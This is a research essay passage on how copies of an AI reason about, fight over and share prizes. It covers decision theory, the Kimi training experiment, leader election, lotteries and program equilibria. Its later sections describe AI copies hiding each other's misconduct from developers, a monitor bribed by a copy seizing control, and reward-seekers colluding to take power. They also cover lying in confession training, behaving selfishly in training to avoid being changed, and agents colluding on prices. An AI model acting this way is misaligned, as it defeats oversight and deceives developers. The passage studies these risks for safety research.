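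The theory also needs an account of what would be true if a computation gave an answer that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that the problem has no solution because it is ill-posed. In practice, the gap seems most troublesome for near-copies. Two runs of one deterministic program on the same text must give the same output, but nobody has a rule for how much one version should infer from its own choice about a version with different fine-tuning or a different prompt.

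### What mirroring does to effort

Copies gain nothing by mirroring each other in a zero-sum game. Suppose two copies play a game in which their payoffs always add up to 100 and neither has an advantage. Whenever they choose alike, each can expect 50. If a copy is certain of being mirrored, all its choices are therefore equally good. If mirroring is only probable, the copy still expects 50 in the mirrored cases whatever it chooses, so its best choice is the one it would make against an independent rival.

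Fighting can shrink the total the copies share, so it matters whether they act alike. In the earlier example, three copies can each wait or spend 20 on a fight for a prize of 100. If the others are certain to do what this copy does, waiting is worth 33.3 and fighting 13.3. If they mirror it only with probability r and otherwise fight, waiting is better when r exceeds 0.4. If they otherwise wait, r must exceed 0.7 for waiting to be better, because a copy that fights alone has more to gain.

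If copies can choose how hard to try but always choose the same effort, they have no reason to make any. In Tullock's contest, a copy's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so if n copies all exert effort x, each has a 1/n chance. If the prize is worth V, each copy's expected gain is V/n − x, which is highest when x is zero and the contest amounts to a lottery that requires no effort.

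For the intermediate case, let r be the probability that all the other copies mirror this copy's effort x, and suppose that otherwise each of them spends a fixed amount y. The copy's expected payoff is

r · V/n + (1 − r) · V · x/(x + (n − 1)y) − x

The first term is the same whatever the copy spends. An extra unit of effort costs 1 in every case but improves the copy's chances only when the others do not mirror it, so the copy does best where

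(1 − r) · V · (n − 1)y/(x + (n − 1)y)² = 1

In a symmetric equilibrium y equals x, and so

x = (1 − r)(n − 1)V/n²

This is the ordinary equilibrium effort multiplied by 1 − r. For three copies and a prize of 100:

| Chance that the others mirror (r) | Each spends | Total loss | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
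| 1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

By the same calculation, mirroring also multiplies the expected total loss in the all-pay auction by 1 − r, where r is the chance that the copies mirror each other. In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 100 and an injury of 200, two copies stop fighting once r reaches one third.

Mirroring helps less if copies do not count everything they spend as a loss. When three copies count only a tenth of it, even a 90% chance of mirroring just reduces their spending to 22.2 each, which is what independent rivals would spend if they counted all of it. For copies that care only about winning, the contest is zero-sum, so each will spend everything its operator allows unless mirroring is certain. Even then, they have no reason to prefer spending nothing to spending the whole budget.

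The formula also assumes that each copy takes r into account when deciding. A copy that reasons causally calculates as if r were zero, however closely the copies' choices actually match. Three such copies will therefore each spend 22.2 and net 11.1, even if each is certain that the other two are spending the same amount.

### The causal theorist's objection

Suppose all three copies are about to spend nothing. A causal theorist will point out that any one of them could spend 1, win for certain and net 99 instead of 33.3, since the other two have already decided in their own processes and its choice cannot affect theirs. *Timeless Decision Theory* states the principle behind this objection: if you prefer one act to another whether or not some fact holds, and your choice cannot causally affect that fact, you should choose the act you prefer.

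The usual reply is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with a million dollars, while people who take both leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the payoffs do not show who chose well.

That answer works less well for copies, because nobody in the contest is rewarding irrationality. A causal theorist can still say that a copy with restrained rivals is lucky to have them, and would do even better by exploiting them. That would be true if the rivals were independent. But if one exact copy tries to exploit the others, they are all trying to do the same, so no copy ever collects the 99.

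The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a critic of causal decision theory, makes the same point with a case that involves no predictor or twin. You must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past causes you to take bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more in either case, and your choice cannot alter the past, so a causal theorist seems bound to take it. But if the past determines your choice, the proposition is false when you take bet 1, so you lose $1, and true when you take bet 2, so you win $1. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* quotes this case but thinks that such cases rely on vagueness about causation.

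Some causal theorists might still cooperate. A predictor could make its prediction by simulating you, so you may be the simulation, in which case your choice does cause the predictor to fill the box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study generalisations of this idea. It gives rivals with self-referring goals little reason to cooperate, because a simulated copy that wants money only for itself has no reason to fill a box for someone else.

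The causal theorist can also justify restraint when an agent expects to be copied. The agent can resolve now to hold back, and later copies will inherit the resolution, so it will cause their restraint. But the resolution cannot restrain copies that already exist. A commenter on *Can you control the past* similarly objects that, in Newcomb's problem, causal theorists who adopted a better theory would still take both boxes whenever the prediction came before they adopted it.

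Copies that hold back can also lose out if another copy reasons differently. Suppose two copies think there is a 0.9 probability that the others will mirror them, and spend 2.2 each, but the third reasons causally and knows what they will spend. It does best by spending 16.6, which gives it a 79% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 62.3. The other two can expect 8.3 each, less than the 11.1 they would get if all three reasoned causally. Shared weights make such a difference less likely, but a different prompt or some extra fine-tuning could produce one.

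### What models think of the puzzles

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) separates the question of which decision theory is right from that of how to implement one in a machine. In a contest between copies, the theory they follow matters more than the one they ought to follow.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in 2024 with a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test understanding, such as what a causal decision theorist would do in a given case, and others test attitudes by asking what the model itself would do where the theories disagree. Models that scored higher on the understanding questions also tended to agree more with evidential decision theory on the attitude questions.

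Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which the company released to selected partners in June 2026, reports the same pattern in more recent models. Models also agreed more with evidential decision theory when they spent more computing time on their answers. Anthropic says this matters because models that lean towards evidential reasoning might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make them poor monitors of their own copies. It adds that this leaning could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

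The dataset scores answers only as agreeing with causal or evidential decision theory, so it can't show whether a model follows functional decision theory instead. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory, and it gave that answer in 10. Mythos 5 may therefore lean towards functional decision theory, which agrees with evidential theory on most of the questions.

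One of these transcripts shows why such answers are hard to interpret. In it, a perfect predictor sends a letter inviting the reader to pay $100 million. Paying would be evidence that a scandal costing $150 million had not happened. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it named the puzzle and the 2017 paper it came from, recalled that the paper recommends refusing, and concluded that this was "the expected answer". So it may have been repeating the literature or trying to satisfy an examiner. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

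### What training rewards

Theory suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning pushes models the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. A policy gives the probability of taking each action, and they call it ratifiable if every action it uses is best given that policy. They proved that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable.

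In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not its next action. Taking both boxes always brings 5 more than taking one. A learner that always took one box would average 10 and a learner that always took both would average 5, yet only always taking both is ratifiable. The learner keeps seeing that the second box adds 5, but it never discovers that the first box is empty because of its habit of taking both.

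Bell and colleagues also note that when a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable only if it forms an equilibrium. This means defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma and, in Tullock's contest with three copies, spending about 22.2 each, as strangers would.

A 2026 post in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, which begins "Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory", extends the argument from training to how a model behaves afterwards. Mallen grants that a model could follow causal decision theory in training and behave differently elsewhere, just as a model could fake good values. But a model that seeks only the reward for its current episode has no motive to do this. If it gave up some reward to help copies in other episodes, training would weaken that habit. It would also have no reason to protect its way of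 deciding from training, since it does not care what happens after the episode.

Mallen limits his claim in two ways. A reward-seeker might change its decision theory after long reflection, and it might praise evidential decision theory in conversation because it expects a reward for doing so.

In a comment on the Redwood Research blog, one reader points out that his argument depends on copies making their random choices separately. If the trainers fixed the randomness so that both copies always acted alike, cooperation would earn more reward and training would reinforce it. The reader also suggests that a model could notice that its actions are evidence about other copies in deployment but not in training, and reason differently in deployment.

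In the discussion under Mallen's post, another reader argues that the result depends on how trainers assign the reward, and that a copy will learn to cooperate if they also reward it when its twin does well. Someone replies that this is true, but that pooling the reward this way only changes the incentives, so that a causal reasoner now has something to gain from cooperating. The disagreement would become important if someone later put the copies in a contest with separate prizes.

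### An experiment with Kimi K2.6

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported a direct test. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 one-round dilemmas. In each prompt, the researchers told Kimi that the other player was the same model, with the same weights and prompt. The dilemmas were stories about subjects as varied as market stalls and mountaineers, and none contained words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate".

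The training method uses group-relative scoring. At each step, the model answers a prompt 16 times. Each answer's score is the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose 90% of the answers in a large group are to cooperate and the rest are to defect. Cooperating earns 1 point against each cooperator and loses 1 against each defector, for an average of 0.8. Defecting earns 2 points against each cooperator and nothing against each defector, for an average of 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, so cooperating scores 0.1 below it and defecting scores 0.9 above it.

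| Share that cooperates | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average | Cooperator's result | Defector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Defecting beats cooperating by one point in every row, so training keeps reinforcing it, even as the group's average falls towards zero. The model would do better if all its answers became more cooperative, but the algorithm only compares answers within a group, with the others held fixed, as a causal theorist would. Subtracting the average mainly makes training less noisy. It doesn't cause the problem, because defectors also have higher raw scores.

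In the market stall scenario, Kimi's reasoning changed along with its choices. In a sample from the first training step, it considered the usual argument for undercutting the other stall, then reasoned that an identical model would do whatever it did, and kept its price. By step 70, when training had converged, it still mentioned the identical model, but it concluded that both copies would see that undercutting was better, and it undercut the other stall.

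The shift also appeared in questions that didn't involve playing a game. When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before training. On the 130 attitude questions in the 2024 dataset, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 changed the other way. Of those 24, only 3 involved a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and 7 involved a predictor.

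The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on games like these. More ordinary training with several agents might have the same effect, though perhaps more weakly and noisily, and developers might easily train it away. The best joint policy also varied between games. In some, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2, so two copies would do best to randomise independently and cooperate about 56% of the time. They would then average 2.5 points each, compared with 1 for steady cooperation. Kimi learned to give up cooperation both in these games and in those where steady cooperation was the best joint policy.

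### Opinions and conduct

The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict. More capable models increasingly reject causal decision theory when asked about it, while the theory of reinforcement learning predicts that training will make them act on it. Both could be true, since a model can give an answer likely to please the questioner and still act in the way its training rewarded. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one of the dataset's developers offers a simpler explanation, that AI companies have not yet done much of the training that would push models towards causal reasoning. Another commenter would like a benchmark of what models do in actual decisions.

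The Kimi experiment shows that conduct and opinion are connected, because rewarding the model for defecting changed its philosophy. It does not show that opinion also shapes conduct, so a model that favours functional decision theory in a questionnaire may not hold back in a contest with its copies.

There is less evidence about what copies do together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of copies acting alike. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Superrational reasoning relies on this kind of similarity, but the result does not show that any agent expected the others to make the same choice.

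Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A copy that expected the others to mirror it would have foreseen that if it defected, they would too. If any of these agents reasoned this way, it did not stop them from defecting.

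## How can identical agents settle who wins without a fight?

Reasoning alike helps copies most when they should all do the same thing. When there is only one prize, the best outcome is for one copy to take it and the rest to leave it, and copies that always choose alike cannot do this. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games played against an exact copy of yourself. In the first, each player picks heads or tails, and both score a point if their choices match. Two copies can both pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and they will score every time. In the second, they score only if their choices differ. Exact copies never score in this game, while two strangers who toss coins score half the time.

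Copies need symmetry breaking to decide peacefully who gets a single prize. Symmetry breaking is any means by which identical agents in identical positions come to act differently. The losers must also accept the result.

### Why identical processors cannot elect a leader

Computer scientists faced this problem with networks of identical processors that had to choose a leader among themselves. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no deterministic program can do this reliably if the processors have no names and the network looks the same from every position.

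The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove that processors in a ring cannot choose a single leader if they all start in the same state and do the same calculations. In each round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and end up in the same state as each other. The next round also starts from identical states, so nothing ever distinguishes them. If one processor declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

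The proof still holds if the processors know how many of them there are, or if each can communicate directly with all the others. More discussion would not help two deterministic copies. If one offers to give way, the other makes the same offer at the same time, and if one changes its mind, so does the other. Uneven message delays may cause the copies to act differently, but Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* shows that no algorithm can rely on this.

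Any lasting difference between the processors solves the problem. For example, if each has its own number, the one with the highest number can lead. Fokkink adds that the leader can then give all the others names, so a group needs to break the symmetry only once.

### Drawing random numbers

Copies without names can use chance instead. Each draws a random number, the highest wins, and they draw again if there is a tie for first place. If each number has k bits, there are N = 2ᵏ possibilities, and the chance that three copies tie for first place is

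3(N − 1)/(2N²) + 1/N²

The first term covers two copies sharing the highest number, and the second covers all three drawing the same one. Ten bits give 1,024 possible numbers, so the chance of a tie for the highest number is 0.15%, about one in 680. Each extra bit roughly halves it. The chance that any two of the three copies draw the same number, including a tie for the lowest, is 0.29%.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh describe a method that doesn't need large numbers. When *a* processors remain, each puts itself forward with probability 1/*a*. If exactly one does, it wins. If several do, only they go on to the next round, and if none do, everyone tries again. Three copies have a 44% chance of finding a winner in the first round and need 2.17 rounds on average. As the group grows, the average approaches only 2.44 rounds.

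Random draws can still fail to produce a single leader if the processors do not know how many of them there are. In a ring of six, each processor and the one opposite it might draw the same random numbers. All six would then see what they would see in a ring of three, so they could elect two leaders. According to *Leader Election*, an estimate of the number of processors helps if it is off by less than a factor of two. Copies of an AI run a similar risk if someone can start more copies without telling the existing ones.

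### Copies that are too alike

Itai and Rodeh assume that each processor has its own independent source of random numbers. The randomness in how a language model picks its words is not a reliable substitute, because some choices are so predictable that many copies make the same one. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", although they could have called it almost anything. In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

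Suppose three copies each make up a "random" number without using a generator, and each has a 60% chance of picking the same favourite, as with the branch name. At least two of them will pick it 65% of the time. If they used a proper ten-bit generator, at least two would match 0.29% of the time. Copies that draw lots should therefore get their numbers from a generator.

Similarity is especially harmful when copies need the same scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A faster program would have given one agent an advantage, but not when all of them had one.

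The same similarity helps agents when they gain by making the same choice. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave between three and eight sellers identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Even without a direct way to communicate, they colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Their situation was like the first coin game, while the job queue was like the second.

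Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on its models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Lotteries, conventions and signals

Rival copies also have a reason to cheat in a draw. If the highest number wins, a copy that wants the prize will announce the maximum, 1,023, whatever it drew. The operator can prevent this by drawing the numbers for them.

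Copies can also settle who wins without the operator if they have labels, say 0, 1 and 2. Each picks one of these numbers at random and publishes it in encrypted form, so that nobody can read it yet or change it later. They then reveal the numbers, add them up and divide by three, and the remainder is the winner's label. The result is fair as long as at least one copy really picks at random. But if the copies are so alike that they all pick the same number, the total is a multiple of three and copy 0 always wins.

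In the running example, with its prize of 100, a fair draw is worth 33.3 to each copy and a fight among all three is worth 13.3. But if nobody enforces the draw, a loser can challenge the winner. Challenging is worth 30 to the loser, an even chance of the prize less the 20 that fighting uses up. Giving way is worth nothing, so the loser fights. The draw holds without enforcement only if fighting uses up more than 50, half the value of the prize.

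Suppose each copy in a fight loses 60 whether or not it wins, and a copy that claims the prize unopposed loses nothing. If nobody claims the prize, the operator draws lots. Claiming is worth 100 if neither rival claims, −10 if one does and −26.7 if both do. If the copies decide independently, in the symmetric equilibrium each claims with probability 5/9 and gains only 6.6 on average. But if they can all see the result of a draw, the winner claims the prize and the others give way, because a copy that challenged the winner would lose 10 on average.

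The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A signal suggests an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its suggestion if the others follow theirs.

A convention such as "the first holder keeps it" can replace the lottery as the signal if every copy can see who the first holder is. Biologists have applied this convention to the hawk-dove game, with owners fighting and intruders retreating. If luck decides which copy arrives first, each still nets 33.3 on average. If copies can use resources to arrive sooner, they will race. When the fastest copy always wins, the race is an all-pay auction, and together they can expect to use up resources worth as much as the prize. A rule that the lowest process number wins gives them no reason to race, but the same copy gets every prize.

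| Arrangement | Each nets if a fight costs 20 | Each nets if a fight costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Lottery, enforced by the operator | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Lottery as a shared signal, not enforced | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| First holder keeps it, luck decides who is first, not enforced | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| First holder keeps it, copies can pay to be first, not enforced | 13.3 | 0 |

When a fight does 20 units of damage, no signal can help the copies avoid one, because each copy does better by fighting, no matter what the others do. If the copies count only a tenth of the damage, a fight would have to do more than 500 units before a loser gave way without enforcement.

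### Why should the loser accept the result?

Political scientists have studied a similar question about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both know they will lose something by fighting. In his example, two sides are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to go to war with an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. The running example is the same, with two copies in place of the states.

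The odds of winning a fight affect which bargains each side will accept. If one side would win with probability p, Fearon finds that both prefer a settlement to a fight when that side's share is between p minus its own losses from fighting and p plus the other side's losses, all measured as fractions of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each copy would lose 20 by fighting, and one copy has an 80% chance of winning because it has more computing time. A fight is worth 60 to that copy and nothing to its rival, so the stronger copy will refuse a random draw with even odds, which is worth only 50. Both would gain from a draw that gave the stronger copy, say, an 80% chance.

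Fearon argues that when a prize cannot be divided, states can still reach a bargain by compensating each other, taking turns or drawing lots. He mentions that Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He accepts that an indivisible prize could make war rational, but he finds this explanation less convincing than his other two.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. He treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If a side wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) of the prize to that side. A lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing is worth p, so both sides prefer it. The risk that the loser won't honour the result stops them from using it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the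 parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

Each of the three copies would agree to the draw beforehand, since it is worth 20 more than the fight. But the two losers would each gain 30 by challenging the winner, so the operator needs a penalty of more than 30 to deter them.

The prospect of future draws can also give losers a reason to accept the result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a strategy for repeated games in which players cooperate until someone defects and then never cooperate again. If the three copies follow it, a loser that challenges the winner gains 30 now but gives up 20 in every later round. Accepting the result is better if the chance of each further round is above 60%. But a copy that stops running when its task ends has no later rounds, so it lacks this reason to accept the result.

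Promises are also hard to keep when the balance of power is about to change. In a model Powell analyses, two states share a stream of benefits, and one of them will soon be stronger. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but it will have no reason to keep its word once it has gained power. If a fight destroys 20% of the benefits and both sides are patient, the declining state attacks at once when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. A copy might have the same reason to act early if its rival were about to gain the power to lock it out of a shared server.

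Fearon's remaining explanation for war is private information. If each side in the $100 example is sure it will win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

Copies may have less to hide than states do, since they know they have the same weights. Fearon also cites the principle that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so copies that shared their full contexts should agree on the odds. But a copy may have a different budget or a head start that only it knows about. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting takes 20 from each copy's payoff, a copy that privately puts its chance of winning above 70% will prefer a fight to an even draw. The others cannot easily tell whether a copy that refuses the draw is strong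 or bluffing.

In their 2022 essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni distinguish conflicts that advanced AI systems fail to avoid even though they are costly by the AIs' own standards from conflicts that are costly to people but not to the AIs. Better ways to make promises and share information can help AIs avoid the first kind but give them no reason to avoid the second.

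If the copies care only about winning, no fine will deter the loser from challenging the winner, because a challenge gives it an even chance of the prize and giving way gives it none. The operator has to make the challenge impossible, for instance by revoking the loser's access to whatever the copies are competing for.

### Programs that read each other's code

An agent can also make a promise credible by writing it into code that its rivals can read. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can compare with their own. In its version of a game, each player submits a program, which reads the other programs' code before choosing a move.

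Suppose each of the three copies submits a program to act for it. Each program compares the other two programs' code with its own. If both are identical to it, it takes part in a fair draw and gives way if it loses. Otherwise, it fights.

When all three copies submit this program, each has an expected payoff of 33.3. Suppose one copy instead submits a program that joins the draw but challenges the winner if it loses. The other two programs detect the difference and fight from the start. That copy can then do no better than fight too, for an expected payoff of 13.3. No copy gains by switching programs, so the three programs are in equilibrium, even though a fight lowers each copy's payoff by only 20 and nobody enforces the draw. The loser would still like to challenge the winner, but the program it submitted commits it to giving way.

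Any difference in the code, even an extra space, breaks the arrangement. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that slightly different versions of such a program, written by different people, will refuse to cooperate with each other. Copies working for different users will have different instructions, so a program that counted the instructions as part of the code would rarely find a match.

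The copies must also be sure that the code they read will run unchanged. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a prompt could serve as the program, with a language model carrying it out. But a model can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so matching prompts give weaker assurance than matching code. The threat of a fight also does little to deter copies that care only about winning, since they do not mind the damage it would cause.

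Researchers have designed more robust programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will too, but Cooper and colleagues note that such proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) instead proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The program cooperates without simulating in a small share of cases, say 1%, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. At 1%, they run 99 simulations on average before one stops, which would take a lot of computation if each simulation were a full run of a language model.

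The method fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and their number tends to grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation they run. Without shared random numbers, the programs can still sustain cooperation in some games, but Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs cannot reach every equilibrium that exact code comparison allows.

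### Keeping the outcome but cutting the cost

Sometimes copies cannot agree on fair odds. One may insist on an 80% chance of winning while another insists on an even draw. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the damage without settling that dispute, called a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it for programs as a change that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever programs they would have used, and makes some player better off in at least one case.

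For example, the three copies could replace every fight, which lowers each copy's payoff by 20, with a mock fight that lowers it by 1 and gives each the same chance of winning. If all three would have fought, each now nets 32.3 on average instead of 13.3. If all three would have waited, nothing changes. They do not have to agree on who deserves the prize or who is stronger.

Making fights less harmful can make them more common, so the improvement is safe only if each copy decides whether to fight as if the loss from a fight were still 20. The copies therefore still have to commit in advance, but to a way of fighting rather than to losing.

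### Who counts as the same agent?

Superrational copies avoid most of these difficulties if each can assume that the others will choose as it does. But what counts as the same choice can depend on what the options are called. In the second coin game, two copies score only if their choices differ. If the names of heads and tails are swapped for one player, they score only if their choices match. Ordinary game theory treats the two versions as the same game, yet exact copies always fail at the first and can always succeed at the second. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* concludes that superrationality must treat options differently depending on their names.

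A similar problem arises in deciding which agents count as the same. The two copies whose users want the same room at 19 and at 23 degrees might each insist on their own user's temperature. If each describes its choice as "I insist on my user's temperature", they are doing the same thing, and each has a reason to compromise so that the other will too. If they describe their choices as "I insist on 19" and "I insist on 23", they are doing different things, and it is less clear what either should infer about the other. The rules of the game do not determine which description is right.

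Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem by counting only identical code as the same, but it therefore refuses to cooperate with almost every other program. A lottery that the operator runs and enforces does not require deciding which agents count as the same, because a copy can take part whatever code it runs and however it reasons about its rivals.

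## Do trained AIs want success for themselves or for any copy?

Three copies of an AI need a lottery to decide which one gets a prize only if each wants the prize for itself. If they haven't been instructed to win, whether they compete depends on what the model came to want during training.

An AI may score well in reinforcement learning because it wants what its trainers intended, or because it is a reward-seeker, which wants the score itself. Copies of a reward-seeker can be rivals if each wants a high score for its own run, which is a self-referring goal, but not if each is satisfied when any copy's run scores well.

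### Mallen's fitness-seekers

Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that reward is only one of several things such a model might want. A motive is fit if training reinforces it and it then shapes the deployed model's behavior. A fitness-seeker wants this success for its own sake, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Mallen describes several pure types of fitness-seeker, though he expects real models to have a mixture of motives.

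The best-known type wants reward on its current episode. An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward, so it need not match a single conversation. If trainers give several copies one score for a joint project, all their work belongs to the same episode, and each copy has a reason to help the others. If the trainers score them separately, each copy is indifferent to how the others do. It will harm another copy only when that raises its own reward, for example when only one of them can be rewarded.

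A more extreme type cares only about the action it is taking now. Reinforcement learning often judges an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less. An AI that wants a high return on its current action has no built-in reason to care about the returns on other actions, even those taken by the same copy. This rarely shows in its behavior, because trainers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode, so every action in it has the same return. It could matter if the trainers also scored each action separately.

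Another type wants influence in deployment, and will give up reward to be the AI that does the work after training. Copies with the same weights mostly keep or lose their deployment together, which gives them a reason to protect each other. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, such a copy might hide another's misconduct, because the developer might otherwise withdraw or retrain the whole model. But it would be a rival to any new version about to take over its work.

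The most hostile type wants more reward than other attempts at the same task. Group-relative scoring, the method used on Kimi, could encourage this. Suppose three attempts each earn 60 points. Each matches the group's average, so training reinforces none of them. If one attempt could cut the other two to 30, the average would fall to 40, and that attempt would be 20 points above average without improving its own work. This can happen only if one attempt can interfere with the others.

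By contrast, some reward-seekers might want reward for every copy that shares their weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* calls this beyond-episode reward-seeking and describes it as much more dangerous, since such copies would probably cooperate to take power. Copies that want reward only for their own episodes would have to make a deal first, unless one of them could take power within a single episode.

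| What the AI wants | Two copies with separate rewards | A copy that monitors another |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on its own episode | Indifferent, or rivals if only one can get the reward | Reports misconduct if reporting pays |
| Return on its current action | The same, and a copy's own actions may also conflict | Reports misconduct if reporting pays |
| Influence in deployment | Partners, unless the developer will keep only one of them | May hide misconduct |
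| More reward than other attempts | Rivals | Reports misconduct if that improves its relative score |
| Reward for every copy | Partners | May hide misconduct |

Selfish copies can be useful to a developer who has one copy watch another. A monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by hiding what it sees, and hiding it risks a low score if the case turns out to be part of its training. But a selfish monitor may take a bribe. The copy it watches could promise to reward it after seizing control, and Mallen points out that the copy would have to give up almost nothing to keep this promise. The monitor might even expect the reward if no one mentions it.

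Mixed motives can make a fight smaller without preventing it. Suppose each of the three copies values every other copy's payoff at a fraction w of its own. In Tullock's contest, each then spends 1 − w times the usual 22.2, so if w is one half, each spends 11.1. Mirroring produces the same reduction for a different reason. Here, each copy spends less because it counts part of the others' loss if it wins the prize, but still counts all of its own spending.

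In the simpler game, where each copy either waits or spends 20 on a fight, all three still fight if w is below 0.4. All three waiting is stable only if w is at least 0.7. So copies could care a good deal about each other and still waste most of what strangers would.

These figures assume that effort lowers a copy's payoff. For a pure reward-seeker, that is true only if the trainers penalise effort, for instance by giving long answers less reward. Otherwise the reward-seeker resembles the copies that care only about winning, and the operator bears the loss.

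### Why training might make copies selfish

Suppose two copies work on the same program and the trainers score each on its own part. One copy could fix a fault in the other's part, which would lower its own score by 5 points and raise the other's by 20. The project would benefit, but training would make such help less common because it lowers the helper's score. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* expects trainers to score each copy's part of a shared project separately, because this gives less noisy feedback than a score for the whole.

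Training a model to confess can also teach each copy to pursue its own score. After a task, the trainers ask the model whether it cheated, and they score the honesty of its answer separately from the task. A model that wants reward only for its current episode would confess. One that wants reward for every copy might deny cheating to keep the developer from closing the loophole for later copies, and it would then score badly on the confession. Debates between copies, and games in which a model plays against itself, could have the same effect.

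Concern for other copies may lower a model's score even when the copies never meet. A model that thinks about later episodes spends time on reasoning that doesn't improve its current score. It may also pass up an obvious way to cheat so that developers don't notice. Mallen makes a related argument against schemers, AIs that seek deployment as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer has to keep working out that it should score well for the sake of that goal. This extra step never changes what it does in training, so the step may disappear, leaving a model that pursues a high score for its own sake.

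A model that wants any copy to succeed could protect that goal by competing with other copies in training, so that the trainers have no reason to change it, and then helping those copies later. Selfish behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of a selfish goal. The post on episodes argues that near-future models are unlikely to be able to keep this up. It also argues that such a model would be constantly tempted to help other copies get reward, because chances to do so come up during training, whereas a schemer that wants paperclips knows it can't make any there.

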